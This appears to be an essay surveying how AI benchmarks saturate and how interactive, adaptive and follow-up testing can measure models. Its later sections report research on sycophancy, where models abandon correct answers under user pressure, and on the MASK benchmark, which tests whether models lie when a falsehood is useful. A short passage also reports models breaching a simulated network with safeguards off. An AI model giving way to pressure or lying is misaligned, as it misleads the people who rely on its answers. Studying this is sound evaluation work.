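At launch in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score of any model on the private games used for official scores, at 0.50%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78% in early July, and about two weeks later Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls what it can remember from one step to the next.

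The foundation's standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface. The model can carry forward notes it chooses to write, but it loses its private reasoning after each move. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses memory features that the model's developer built. It keeps the private reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets too long.

OpenAI had pressed for this in July. Its *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* blamed GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result on a harness that discarded the model's reasoning and cut off older history. OpenAI trains its models to work with both, and ChatGPT keeps both. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation replied that official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. By September, the foundation had decided to publish both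 kinds of result.

The choice of harness changes which model leads. The foundation's results table lists 97.7% for Fable 5.2 without naming the harness. This can't be the model's standard score, which Faisal gives as 81.2% (the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz had earlier reported 79%).

| Model | Standard harness | With the developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
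| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

In the right-hand column the benchmark is saturated, with four models within 2.5 points of each other at the very top of the scale. The same four are spread over 31 points in the middle column. Fable 5.2's 10.9-point lead over GPT-6.2 Astra in that column is less certain than it looks, because the official set has only 55 games and ARC Prize's testing policy is to use a single run without averaging. If each game were simply won or lost, the standard error of the gap would be about 8 points. Partial credit makes the true figure smaller, but working out how much smaller would require the scores for each game.

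### What the two harnesses measure

The Provider Adapter contains no knowledge of the games, so the extra 37 points that GPT-6 Astra gained with it can't have come from hints. The model must have been able to work out nearly all the rules already, but on the standard harness it was losing track of what it had worked out. This fits the results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, where Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and its reasoning effort set to "none", far more than it scored at maximum effort without the adapter. On games that the model solved both ways, it used about half as many tokens with the adapter, presumably because it did not have to keep working out the same things again.

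The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the harness's role. Two months earlier, the same kind of memory had only about tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score, leaving it far short of 99.9%. The top scores required both a good memory and a much better model.

Which number to use depends on the comparison. The standard harness is the obvious choice for ranking companies' models under equal conditions, and it usefully measures whether a model knows what to write down. Astra's notes in one game included the coordinates of each control and a shorthand for planned sequences of moves. The adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with people, since the human testers did not forget their reasoning after every move. It is also closer to what a customer gets, but the preserved reasoning is hidden, so outsiders can't check what the model was carrying forward.

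Harnesses built specially for these games can raise scores sharply, but not always. Before launch, the foundation tested one from Duke University with Claude Opus 4.6. The score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on a variant of another, which suggests that the designers had built in a strategy that suited some games and not others. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program and test it against what happened. Their 99% is on the public games, and when a game scored below 80, they reran it with a stronger model and kept the better result. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry whose agents keep files of confirmed rules and discarded guesses. It scored 75.56% with an open model on a single graphics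 card, though this also took many other engineering choices.

With its adapter, Astra at maximum effort beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and needed about half as many actions on average. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could finish the games. However, Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 if they completed it.

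It is unclear how far the ability extends beyond these games. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a longtime critic of claims about language models, calls the result impressive and says the key unknown is how robust it is. The foundation points out that its games are deterministic and have definite endings, unlike most real work. Developers could also have trained on invented games of the same type, as the foundation believes they did with puzzles. The foundation checks for leaks by comparing scores on public and private games, but that comparison is hard to interpret here because the launch paper describes the public games as easier than the private ones, while the current testing policy describes them as harder.

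### How much time interaction bought

Making the benchmark interactive did very little to delay saturation. Nine months after the release of ARC-AGI-2, the best commercial model still scored below 40%, while scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% to 99.9% in less than six months. The comparison is a bit unfair to the games, because they were released when models were already much stronger and improving faster.

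In July 2026, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 scored 92.5% and 90.4% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, but Opus 5 led by 22 points on the ARC-AGI-3 games. The games continued to separate leading models for about two months, and they still separate weaker ones. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a Thinking Machines model, scored 83.9% and 81.7% on the puzzles but 72.4% and 2.6% on the games. Some of the gap on the games may be due to the harness, which the results table does not give.

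A different interactive test saturated just as abruptly. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both models had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, and the network had no active defenders. A setup error also gave the models extra access at the start, which made the test easier than intended. Still, the success rate rose from zero to 100% of completed runs in one generation of models, so the test is of little use for ranking the next one.

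### Epoch AI's recipe

The research group Epoch AI proposed a different answer to saturation in *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026). The piece starts with GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that lasted a remarkably long time but is now "clearly saturated". Like most reasoning tests, GPQA has questions in text, answers that are easy to grade, and short tasks, and human experts can do them. Epoch AI argues that tests with all four properties are no longer informative, but that a test can still be informative if its designers give up any one of them.

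Text is the easiest to give up. Epoch AI's staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models at which step in the manual each part first appears. The best models got around 40%. This is better evidence that visual tasks have some room left than ARC-AGI, which Epoch AI says arguably belongs in this category too. ARC-AGI-3 was saturated four months after Epoch AI said this, and its games don't really test vision. Models receive the grids as numbers, and the foundation found in early trials that perceiving them was not what held models back.

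Longer tasks might last as benchmarks, but according to the newsletter, models can improve quickly on these too. Claude Mythos scored 80% on one test of keeping track of very long texts, where earlier models had scored under 40%. Epoch AI is more hopeful about long runs of card games such as Magic: The Gathering, where a player should improve from game to game, and about big software projects such as a C compiler as efficient as the ones people use.

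Benchmarks that give up easy grading need human judges, who can come from existing contests and journals. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the contestants', and Epoch AI would like to see models submit work to law reviews and short-story contests. Human judging would avoid the problem with SWE-bench Verified, whose automatic tests rejected correct fixes. But judges disagree, and a contest held once a year yields very few results. Such a contest could show that five models all do excellent work but not how they rank.

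The remaining option, which seems the most durable, is to set tasks beyond what human experts can do. Epoch AI's example is a collection of unsolved mathematics problems whose solutions a program can check. Individual problems will drop off such a list because AI is now solving famous open problems. According to Faisal, these include the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge proved working with Claude. Optimization tasks, such as making a program run faster or training a better model, are more durable because later systems can still improve on the best human result after one has matched it.

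ARC-AGI-3 kept all of these, except perhaps text. Its tasks are short, a formula grades them, and people could do them when models could not. Interaction made the test harder in a new way, but scores were still capped at the human baseline, and models reached that cap within months. The games could have ranked models for longer with a different scoring method. A model can get 100% whether it needs half as many actions as the human baseline or a quarter as many. The foundation has already estimated the fewest actions that a player who knew the rules would need on each level, and scoring against that number would leave the best models room to improve. Instead, it is building ARC-AGI-4, which will require models to come up with new ideas and is planned for early 2027.

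## Examiners who choose the next question

Every model that takes ARC-AGI-3 plays the same games, whereas an examiner in an oral exam hears each answer before deciding what to ask next. The examiner can ask for details if an answer is vague, or look for the step where the reasoning failed if it is wrong. But two models may then take quite different tests, which makes their results hard to compare.

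### Mathematicians in conversation

*Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions* (2023) describes an early example. In April 2023, Collins, Jiang and colleagues had volunteers, ranging from undergraduates to professors, prove theorems with a language model's help. The models were OpenAI's InstructGPT, ChatGPT and GPT-4, which are now so old that the study is mainly of historical interest.

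The researchers took 54 problems from ProofWiki, an online collection of proofs, nine in each of six undergraduate subjects. On a website called CheckMate, the volunteers first rated how confident they were of solving a problem alone. They then asked a model for whatever help they wanted, in up to 20 exchanges. They worked on a different problem with each model and didn't know which model was which.

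Afterward they rated every reply from 0 to 6 on two scales. For mathematical correctness, 0 was for replies without any mathematics, 1 meant "completely incorrect or nonsensical", and 6 meant completely correct. For helpfulness, 0 meant actively harmful, 3 meant unlikely to help or hurt, and 6 meant definitely helpful. The study's 25 entries contained 261 exchanges.

The two ratings usually agreed, with a correlation of 0.83. But one of GPT-4's replies got 2 for correctness, which meant several critical errors, and 4 for helpfulness, because it outlined a correct proof and included the theorem that the proof needed. Other replies got 6 for correctness and 3 for helpfulness, which could happen when they were long-winded. A grader that checked only correctness would have ranked the first reply below these, even though it was rated more helpful.

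The ratings have a serious weakness because the volunteers who most needed help were the least able to judge it. Some who had doubted they could solve a problem gave wrong replies full marks for correctness. In one such reply, the model misstated the degree of a polynomial and built its argument on the mistake. The same person also rated both correctness and helpfulness, so a convincing reply could earn high marks on both scales whether or not it was sound. The true correlation between the two may therefore be weaker than 0.83. Collins and colleagues recommend that outsiders rate the conversations as well.

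Freely chosen questions were most useful for finding out why a model had failed. The number theorist William Hart, one of the co-authors, asked GPT-4 to show that

3 = √(1 + 2√(1 + 3√(1 + ⋯)))

It couldn't, so he suggested starting from 3 and working inward one root at a time. The next root has to equal 4 and the one after that 5, which reveals the pattern. GPT-4 followed the suggestion but made elementary mistakes on every attempt. Hart concluded that high-school algebra, rather than the depth of the mathematics, very often held the model back. This is no longer true of the leading models, but a benchmark that only marked the proof wrong could not have revealed it.

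### When the model asks the questions

Volunteers are slow, and those in the CheckMate study got through about three problems each. An obvious remedy is to have a language model ask the questions. *JudgeAgent* (2025) describes an automated examiner that asks follow-up questions and makes them harder or easier depending on the answers.

Automated examiners can give answers away, however. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) describes a system for examining students by text chat that divides the work between two models to prevent this. A hidden evaluator has the marking scheme and tracks the student's progress, while the interviewer receives only guidance on what to ask next. After reviewing the transcripts, the developers still saw a need to make sure that students got credit only for their own ideas, not the interviewer's.

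In *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026), Yue, Zhu and colleagues have the model under test ask the questions instead of answering them. A second model, called the judge, has the solution and answers the questions. The test therefore measures how well a model can work out what it needs to know. In one task, the model reads a short, odd story and has to explain it. For example, a rude schoolchild knocks a man over in the street and taunts him, and the man is delighted. The explanation is that the man is nearly 30 and the child has taken him for a pupil. In each of its 20 turns, the model can either ask a yes-or-no question, which the judge answers with "yes", "no", "both" or "irrelevant", or propose an explanation, which the judge marks correct or incorrect. All six models in the study scored 0% when they had to explain the stories without asking anything.

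The mathematics task has the same format. It uses hard problems from Humanity's Last Exam, and the model asks whether intermediate claims are true. In the web-page task, the model starts from an incomplete description of a page and has 20 rounds to reproduce the page in code. In each round it submits a draft and asks one yes-or-no question about what to change.

Two other games have no judge. In the Trust Game, two models repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and nothing if neither does. If only one cooperates, it loses 1 point and the other gets 3. In the second game, all six models play poker at the same table.

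| Task | Size | Highest score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story puzzles | 46 puzzles | Gemini-3-flash, 30.4% | Qwen3-max, 4.3% |
| Mathematics | 52 problems | Grok-4.1-fast, 76.9% | Kimi-k2, 34.6% |
| Web pages | 50 pages | GPT-5-mini, 57.6 points | Kimi-k2, 49.0 points |
| Trust Game | every pair of models | Qwen3-max, 1.87 points a round | DeepSeek-v3.2, 1.65 points a round |

These tests are small. GPT-5-mini came second on the puzzles with 17.4%, six puzzles behind Gemini-3-flash, but the standard error of that 13-point gap is about 9 points, so chance could explain it. In the Trust Game, only Qwen3-max and GPT-5-mini did better than a simple program that cooperates until its opponent betrays it, then never cooperates again.

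Yue and colleagues compare the interactive mathematics scores with those from repeated unaided attempts that used about the same number of tokens. The unaided scores were roughly 20–50% lower, and the researchers conclude that repeated attempts can underestimate a model's ability. But the judge also helps the model in the interactive version. In one published example, a model had to count the lists of integers that a certain procedure could never reduce to zeros. It tried one criterion after another, and the judge confirmed the right one on the model's sixth question. Counting the lists was then easy, and the model never had to prove the criterion. For Grok-4.1-fast, matching the number of tokens also meant comparing up to 20 turns with the judge to a single unaided attempt. Its 76.9% is a score for solving problems with hints, so it would be a mistake to compare it with an ordinary mathematics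 score.

The web-page results are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Grok-4.1-fast improved from 53.2 points with one round to 57.1 with twenty, while Kimi-k2 gained only 0.15. Some of Grok's improvement may have come from the extra chances to revise its code rather than from the judge's answers.

### Adaptive tests

Psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities, has a much older way of using earlier answers. In computerized adaptive testing, a program picks each question from a fixed pool, based on which earlier questions the test taker got right. It doesn't follow up on the content of an answer, as an oral examiner would. The program is designed to estimate ability with as few questions as possible, by skipping those that are obviously too easy or too hard.

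The method relies on item response theory, which gives each test taker an ability *θ* and each question a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*. The probability of a right answer is

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

If a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, *b*, the probability of a correct answer, *P*, is one half. Discrimination, *a*, is how steeply *P* rises with ability around that point. Questions with a wrong answer in the key often have low discrimination, because strong models are marked wrong on them about as often as weak ones. Researchers estimate *a* and *b* beforehand from the answers of many other models.

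At each step, the program asks the question that provides the most information about *θ*. For this formula, the information is

*I* = *a*²*P*(1 − *P*)

*P*(1 − *P*) is largest when *P* is one half, so the best question discriminates well and gives the model about an even chance of answering correctly.

Suppose the estimate of *θ* is 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and three questions are left. Question 1 has *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 0, question 2 is harder (*a* = 1.5, *b* = 2), and question 3 discriminates poorly (*a* = 0.5, *b* = 0). Their information values are 0.56, 0.10 and 0.06, so the program asks question 1. It then finds the value of *θ* that best fits both the earlier estimate and the new answer. A right answer raises the estimate to 0.49, and a wrong one lowers it to −0.49. In both cases the standard deviation shrinks to about 0.82. The program recalculates the information at the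 new estimate and asks question 2 after a right answer or question 3 after a wrong one.

Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, found that very few questions can be enough to predict a model's scores on tasks it has not been tested on. They collected the answers of 65 models to 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. In each trial, they used 55 of the models to estimate the properties of the questions. They gave the other ten an adaptive test on some of the tasks and predicted their scores on 112 other tasks. After 16 questions, the predictions were off by less than 7 percentage points on average.

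Their version of the formula has three abilities instead of one, including a general ability that affects every question. A few questions can predict so much because models that do well on one task tend to do well on others, and a single factor explains almost 70% of the variation in the answers. Krumdick and colleagues also had the program weigh each question's information against the tokens it uses, which cut the tokens needed to reach the same accuracy from 141,000 to 22,000.

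An average error of 7 points is small enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but too large to rank leading models, which are often within a point or two of each other. The 112 tasks were new only to the ten models under test. The other 55 models had already answered all the questions, so the result doesn't show that 16 questions can predict scores on a benchmark that nobody has run yet. Most of the tasks were short, with clear right answers, and the main analysis left out reasoning models. A small check with one reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found no significant loss of accuracy.

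### Comparing models that faced different questions

The main objection to all these tests is that two models' scores might differ because of the questions and not the models. In CheckMate, for example, InstructGPT's replies on algebra problems averaged 5.0 for correctness and GPT-4's averaged 3.7, although GPT-4 was most often the volunteers' favorite overall. But the volunteers had tried only two algebra problems with InstructGPT and three with GPT-4, and no volunteer had used the same problem for both.

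The volunteers also asked for help in different ways. Those who had used AI a lot tended to ask about a definition or a single step, while others more often pasted in the whole problem. Two of the problems contained mistakes, which some volunteers left out without noticing, for instance by giving the model a theorem's name instead of its text. Two models could therefore get different questions on the same problem.

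Raw scores from an adaptive test can't be compared across models, because the program looks for questions that each model has an even chance of getting right. A weak model and a strong one can both score about 50%. Evaluators instead use item response theory to estimate each model's ability, *θ*, on a common scale. A model that gets half of the hard questions right has a higher estimated ability than one that gets half of the easy ones right.

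Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, tested this on six models at many stages of training. They used results on one benchmark to predict how the models would rank on another that tests the same ability, and they measured how erratically the results changed during training. Lower numbers are better in both columns.

| Method, with 50 questions per benchmark | Average error in rank | Fluctuation during training |
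|---|---|---|
| Random questions, percentage correct | 15.2 | 19.1 |
| Random questions, estimated ability | 11.1 | 15.7 |
| Adaptive questions, estimated ability | 8.8 | 6.5 |

Most of the improvement in predicting ranks came from the common scale, and most of the reduction in noise came from the choice of questions. This is direct evidence that models can be compared even when they answer different questions. The adaptive method also selected fewer mislabeled questions, with an average of 0.01 in a 100-question test from MMLU, compared with 0.75 when the questions were chosen at random.

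A common scale also allows testing to stop early. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) describes a method that stops once it has separated the models at a chosen level of confidence. It needs 32% fewer questions than adaptive tests of a fixed length because it uses most of its questions on closely matched models.

The scale is least dependable for the newest and strongest models, the ones that saturated benchmarks fail to separate. Questions that no earlier model could answer all get the same maximum difficulty, so the test can't show how much better a new model is. Hofmann and colleagues recommend updating the estimates regularly, but that doesn't help if the pool has no hard questions left. The formula also assumes that a question is equally hard for any two models of the same ability. This is false if one of them saw the question in training, and one or two leaked questions could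 matter a lot in a test of 16.

The scale also doesn't extend to a true oral exam, because nobody has measured the difficulty of a question the examiner has just made up. Testers can instead use the same examiner for every model, with the same instructions and number of turns, so that the same policy produces the questions even though they differ between models.

Experiments that replaced the judge give the closest evidence on whether this is enough. When Yue and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-flash judge the web pages instead, Grok-4.1-fast's score fell from 57.2 to 31.3. The four models retested stayed in the same order, but GPT-5-mini's lead over Grok grew from 0.8 points to 10.9. In a larger test, *Query Your Way Out* (Cheng, Yang and Xu, 2026) had 13 models identify 960 specialist concepts by asking multiple-choice questions for up to 15 turns. The best model, GPT-5, succeeded 33.4% of the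 time. Using a different model to answer the questions changed the scores but left the ranking almost the same (rank correlation 0.96).

A fixed judge therefore seems good enough for ranking models, though not for comparing scores or gaps across studies. But an examiner that chooses the questions has more influence over the result, and neither experiment tested one, because their judges only answered questions.

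*Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses no judge. In its 474 logic games, a program answers the model's queries, and every game has five fixed levels of difficulty. Gemini-3.1-pro and Claude-4.5 had similar success rates (74.2% and 73.6%), but Gemini's successes took an average of 6.8 turns and Claude's took 12.9. Using a program makes the comparison much cleaner, but it limits the test to questions that a program can answer.

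Testers can also hold many conversations with each model, so that lucky and unlucky lines of questioning average out. They may need more conversations than they expect. Yue and colleagues ran ten poker tables of 500 hands each. Gemini-3-flash won an average of 31.8 chips a hand, and GPT-5-mini won 22.2. Results varied so much between tables that, by a rough calculation, establishing a lead of that size would take nearly 300 tables.

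Averaging also reduces only random error. In the Trust Game, the ranking changed noticeably with the expected length of a match, and playing more matches can't determine which length is right. Similarly, if an automated examiner tends to ask easier questions after confident-sounding answers, the average score over a thousand conversations will still reflect that bias.

Of these remedies, the common scale has the strongest evidence, but only for questions with definite answers that many models have already attempted. For open conversation, it is probably best to use a fixed examiner, hold many conversations, and start every model on the same problems. CheckMate's volunteers couldn't repeat the same problems with every model, because someone who has just worked through a proof with one model can't come to it fresh with the next. An automated examiner can begin each conversation with no memory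 of the last, so that only the follow-up questions differ.

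## Follow-up questions that test whether an answer holds

Follow-up questions can also catch contradictions, which a benchmark misses when it marks each answer separately. Suppose a test contains many pairs of questions such as "Is the Danube longer than the Rhine?" and "Is the Rhine shorter than the Danube?" Both questions in a pair have the same right answer, so a model contradicts itself if it gets only one of them right. Two models could each get 80% of the first questions and 80% of the second questions right, even if one contradicts itself more often than the other.

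Model A makes its mistakes on the same pairs both times. It is right twice in 80% of the dialogues and wrong twice in the other 20%, so it never contradicts itself. Model B's mistakes on the two questions are independent. It is right twice in 64% of the dialogues, wrong twice in 4%, and contradicts itself in the remaining 32% (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). If its mistakes never fell on the same pair, it would contradict itself in 40%, the maximum possible for a model that scores 80% on each question.

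Both models score 80% on a benchmark, but using them would be quite different. Model A gets both answers right more often, but when it makes a mistake, the user can't tell from its answers. Model B makes at least one mistake in 36% of dialogues, and a user who compares its answers would notice a problem in eight out of nine of those dialogues.

### Building the second question from the first answer

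Testers can write simple pairs like these in advance. For most answers, though, the examiner has to choose the second question after seeing the answer, because what would contradict it depends on what the model said. An examiner might ask who was US president when Apollo 11 landed on the Moon. If the model answers Nixon, the examiner can ask when Nixon took office; if Johnson, when Johnson left office; and if Kennedy, when Kennedy died. The examiner then asks for the date of the landing. A model that has answered Kennedy, 1963 and July 1969 has contradicted itself, and the examiner can tell without knowing who was president.

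A test that branches like this soon becomes too big to memorize. If the examiner distinguishes five kinds of answer at each step and asks six questions, the full tree contains 3,906 questions. Any one model sees only six of them, so a leaked transcript gives away very little. But a model that answers everything correctly always gets the same six questions, and a developer who knew the examiner's plan could train a model on those alone. To prevent this, the examiner needs several possible follow-ups to each answer. With three to choose from each time, even a model that is always right could face any of 243 different series of questions.

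In *LM vs LM*, Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) had one language model cross-examine another in this way. The examiner receives a factual claim made by the other model and asks questions about it. After reading the answers it can ask more, for up to five rounds, and then it rules the claim correct or incorrect. In one example, the claim was that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. When the examiner asked who the Greek god of marriage was, the other model answered Hymenaeus. The examiner asked for more about Hymenaeus and then rejected the claim.

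With ChatGPT in both roles and a majority vote over three examinations, the method caught 76–84% of the false claims on four sets of questions. Asking ChatGPT whether it was sure caught 18–36%. The contribution of the later rounds of questions is less clear. With GPT-3, leaving them out lowered a combined measure of accuracy on trivia questions from 77.2 to 71.1. However, the 77.2 came from the majority vote, and a single full examination scored only 72.1. If the shortened version was also a single examination, the later rounds added only one point and most of the method's success came from the first round, though its questions already depended on the model's claim.

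### Challenging right answers

Most studies of follow-ups use fixed messages instead of an examiner. Fixed messages make models easier to compare than an adaptive test does, but they are also easier to train for. In *Ask Again, Then Fail*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2023) borrowed three kinds of question from teaching. The closed question was "Are you sure?" The open question expressed disagreement and told the model to think again. The leading question suggested a particular wrong answer and asked what the model thought. They sent follow-ups only when the model's first answer was right, using either one of these questions or all three in turn.

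They measured the loss of accuracy in two ways:

*Modification* = accuracy before − accuracy after

*Modification rate* = modification / accuracy before

The rate is the share of its right answers that the model gave up. ChatGPT's accuracy on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, fell from 66.7% to 22.0% after "Are you sure?", a modification of 44.7 points and a rate of 67%. On eight sets of questions, the models gave up right answers after all three kinds of message, and they gave up more after a series of messages than after one. On mathematics problems, Google's PaLM 2 gave up an average of 37% of its right answers after the first message, 81% after the second and 97% after the third.

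These models are obsolete, and some of the figures are hard to interpret. On a test about whether a coin ends up heads or tails, ChatGPT's original accuracy was 47%, no better than guessing. It abandoned 91% of its right answers when the user disagreed, but most of those were probably lucky guesses that it had little basis for defending. On one arithmetic test, PaLM 2's modification rate after leading questions was 92% at temperature 0, 24% at 0.4 and 89% at 1. Xie and colleagues found no clear pattern in the effect of temperature, so a rate measured at one setting may be a poor guide to the rate at another.

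In *Firm or Fickle?*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2025) used longer conversations. They added five messages to the original three, including an insult, an appeal to expertise and a claim that most people disagree. In one experiment they repeated the same message for eight rounds, and in the other they sent all eight messages in random order. They again followed only questions the model had first answered correctly.

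Their main measure, position-weighted consistency, gives more weight to early rounds. If *s_i* is 1 when the answer in round *i* is right and 0 when it is wrong, with the original answer as round 0, then

PWC = Σ_i *s_i* *γ*^*i*, with 0 < *γ* < 1/2

Because *γ* is below one half, each round counts for more than all the later ones together. Suppose *γ* is 0.4 and there are three follow-ups. A model that gives way only at the last one scores 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 = 1.56, while one that gives way at the first but then recovers scores 1 + 0.16 + 0.064 = 1.22, although both were right three times out of four. A model that holds at the first follow-up but is wrong at the last two scores 1.40, which beats the model that recovered, even though it was right less often and ended with the wrong answer. The measure therefore suits cases in which a user is likely to act on an early reply better than cases in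 which a user argues until satisfied, where the final answer matters more.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest original accuracy but was not the most consistent model. It got 85% of the questions right at first and averaged 63% over the follow-ups, with a PWC of 1.51. GPT-4o went from 78% to 71%, with a PWC of 1.69.

In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, three of the same researchers (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested nine newer models with the shuffled messages. Eight had a significantly higher PWC than GPT-4o. Claude 4.5 did not, although it again had the best original accuracy. The table covers six of the nine models.

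| Model | Right at first | Later wrong at least once | Share | PWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 621 questions | 30 | 5% | 1.795 |
| GPT-5.1 | 578 | 33 | 6% | 1.780 |
| GPT-5.2 | 576 | 76 | 13% | 1.766 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 640 | 103 | 16% | 1.755 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 643 | 260 | 40% | 1.727 |
| Claude 4.5 | 664 | 347 | 52% | 1.675 |

The models have similar PWC scores but wavered at very different rates. Claude 4.5 also returned to the right answer for good on about half of the questions where it had wavered, which its score doesn't show. Suggesting a specific wrong answer was the most or second most effective message for every model. But accuracy can fall in long conversations whatever the user says, so the challenges may not have caused all of these changes.

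### Three reasons an answer can change

A model might change its answer because the user disagreed, which researchers call sycophancy, because it reconsidered and corrected a mistake, or simply by chance. Xie and colleagues' modification rate can't distinguish sycophancy from chance, and it can't measure corrections because they challenged only right answers.

A model may change its answer at random when asked again, so a test of how it responds to disagreement needs a control. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replay a conversation that contains a question, the model's answer, one line of disagreement and a request to answer again. The control is the same conversation without the line of disagreement. They measure the effect of the disagreement as the share of answers that change with the line minus the share that change without it. In one example, Claude Sonnet 5 said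 that pouring water on an open wound to clean it was acceptable, as it had in all 21 of its earlier answers. It repeated this answer in the control but switched to "wrong" when the user disagreed.

To find corrections as well, testers need to challenge both right and wrong answers. An invented example shows how the comparison works for yes-or-no questions:

| Original answer | Changes when asked again | Changes after disagreement | Effect of disagreement |
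|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 8% | 30% | 22 points |
| Wrong | 12% | 55% | 43 points |

The first column of percentages measures random variation. The 22 points are right answers that the model gave up because of the disagreement. The 43 points in the second row can't all be counted as justified corrections, because a model that always gave way would also change its wrong answers. Disagreement changed wrong answers 21 points more often than right ones, which is the evidence that the model reconsidered.

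Huang and Zhang made this comparison with arithmetic problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 51 points more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a right one when the user gave an opinion, and 65 points more likely when the user mildly questioned the answer. It often redid the calculation. Its replies showed working 15% of the time in the control and at least 70% of the time after most of the polite challenges, and the great majority of the replies with working reached the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 also changed many answers, but after the user gave an opinion, it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones. When it showed no working, it switched 98% of the time. A simple count of changed answers would not reveal this difference between the models.

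Whether a model changes its answer also depends on how the user disagrees. On 240 moral questions, Huang and Zhang compared users who stated the opposite view with users who only questioned the answer. The rankings of ten leading models under the two kinds of challenge were almost unrelated (rank correlation −0.01). GPT-5 mini's rate of changing its answer rose by 38 points after a fairly confident opinion but by only 5 after a mild challenge. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the mild challenge had more effect (22 points against 13). Neither had much effect on Claude Opus 5. It therefore makes little sense to give each model a single sycophancy score.

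Benchmarks can mix up these kinds of challenge by accident. In SycEval, an earlier benchmark, models seemed to give way more often when the user objected before the model answered than afterward. But in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) noticed that SycEval's milder early objections named an answer, while the milder late ones did not. When they added a named answer to the late objections, the result reversed in three of five tests. They also took 20 samples per question, because greedy decoding would hide the problem in a model that gives way only 20% of the time.

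A user who says "I think you're wrong" offers no evidence, so even a well-controlled comparison of right and wrong answers is a weak test of whether a model responds properly to evidence. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested responses to pressure and to evidence separately on four small open models. The user suggested a wrong answer when the model had answered correctly, and supplied a note with relevant evidence when it had not. Llama-3.1-8B gave up 70.5% of its right answers under pressure and corrected 60.7% of its wrong ones when given the evidence. Qwen3-8B gave up only 17.1% of its right answers but corrected a slightly smaller share of its wrong ones (53.7%).

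They then trained the models to resist pressure. On a set of fact-checking questions, the training reduced Llama's rate of giving way by 33 points, but it also reduced its use of evidence by 54 points. Training the models on both resisting pressure and using evidence helped only partly. A benchmark that rewards models for never changing their answers would therefore encourage developers to build models that resist changing their answers even when given evidence.

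How firmly the model held its answer also matters, because it is reasonable to reconsider a near guess when questioned. Huang and Zhang found that stated opinions had about 40 points more effect on questions where a model's own answers were already split than on those where it always gave the same answer. But *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that asking "Are you sure?", which gives a model no new information, made finished open models abandon 6–52% of their right answers even among the fifth they held most firmly.

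Sycophancy persists in current models, though instructions can reduce it. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in conversations with user simulators, language models that play the human side. An instruction to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight. It also made seven of them significantly more likely to be cold toward users who needed sympathy, so a low rate of sycophancy does not by itself show that a model handles disagreement well.

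### Comparing what a model says with what it believes

In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), Ren, Agarwal and colleagues use a related test that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says when it has a reason to lie, without challenging an earlier answer. They define a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing pushes it toward a different one, so the test does not depend on whether models believe things as people do.

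Each of the 1,500 scenarios concerns one claim that a tester can check, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. One prompt puts the model in a situation where a false statement would be useful, such as writing a press release or a grant proposal. Other prompts ask about the same fact neutrally. A language model reads the replies and records what each says about the claim, and a program compares the results. If what the model says under pressure differs from the belief it gave in its neutral replies, it has lied. If the two agree, it was honest, even if the belief is false. A model that thinks the poverty rate was 8% and says so under pressure is honest but inaccurate, since the true figure was 11.4%.

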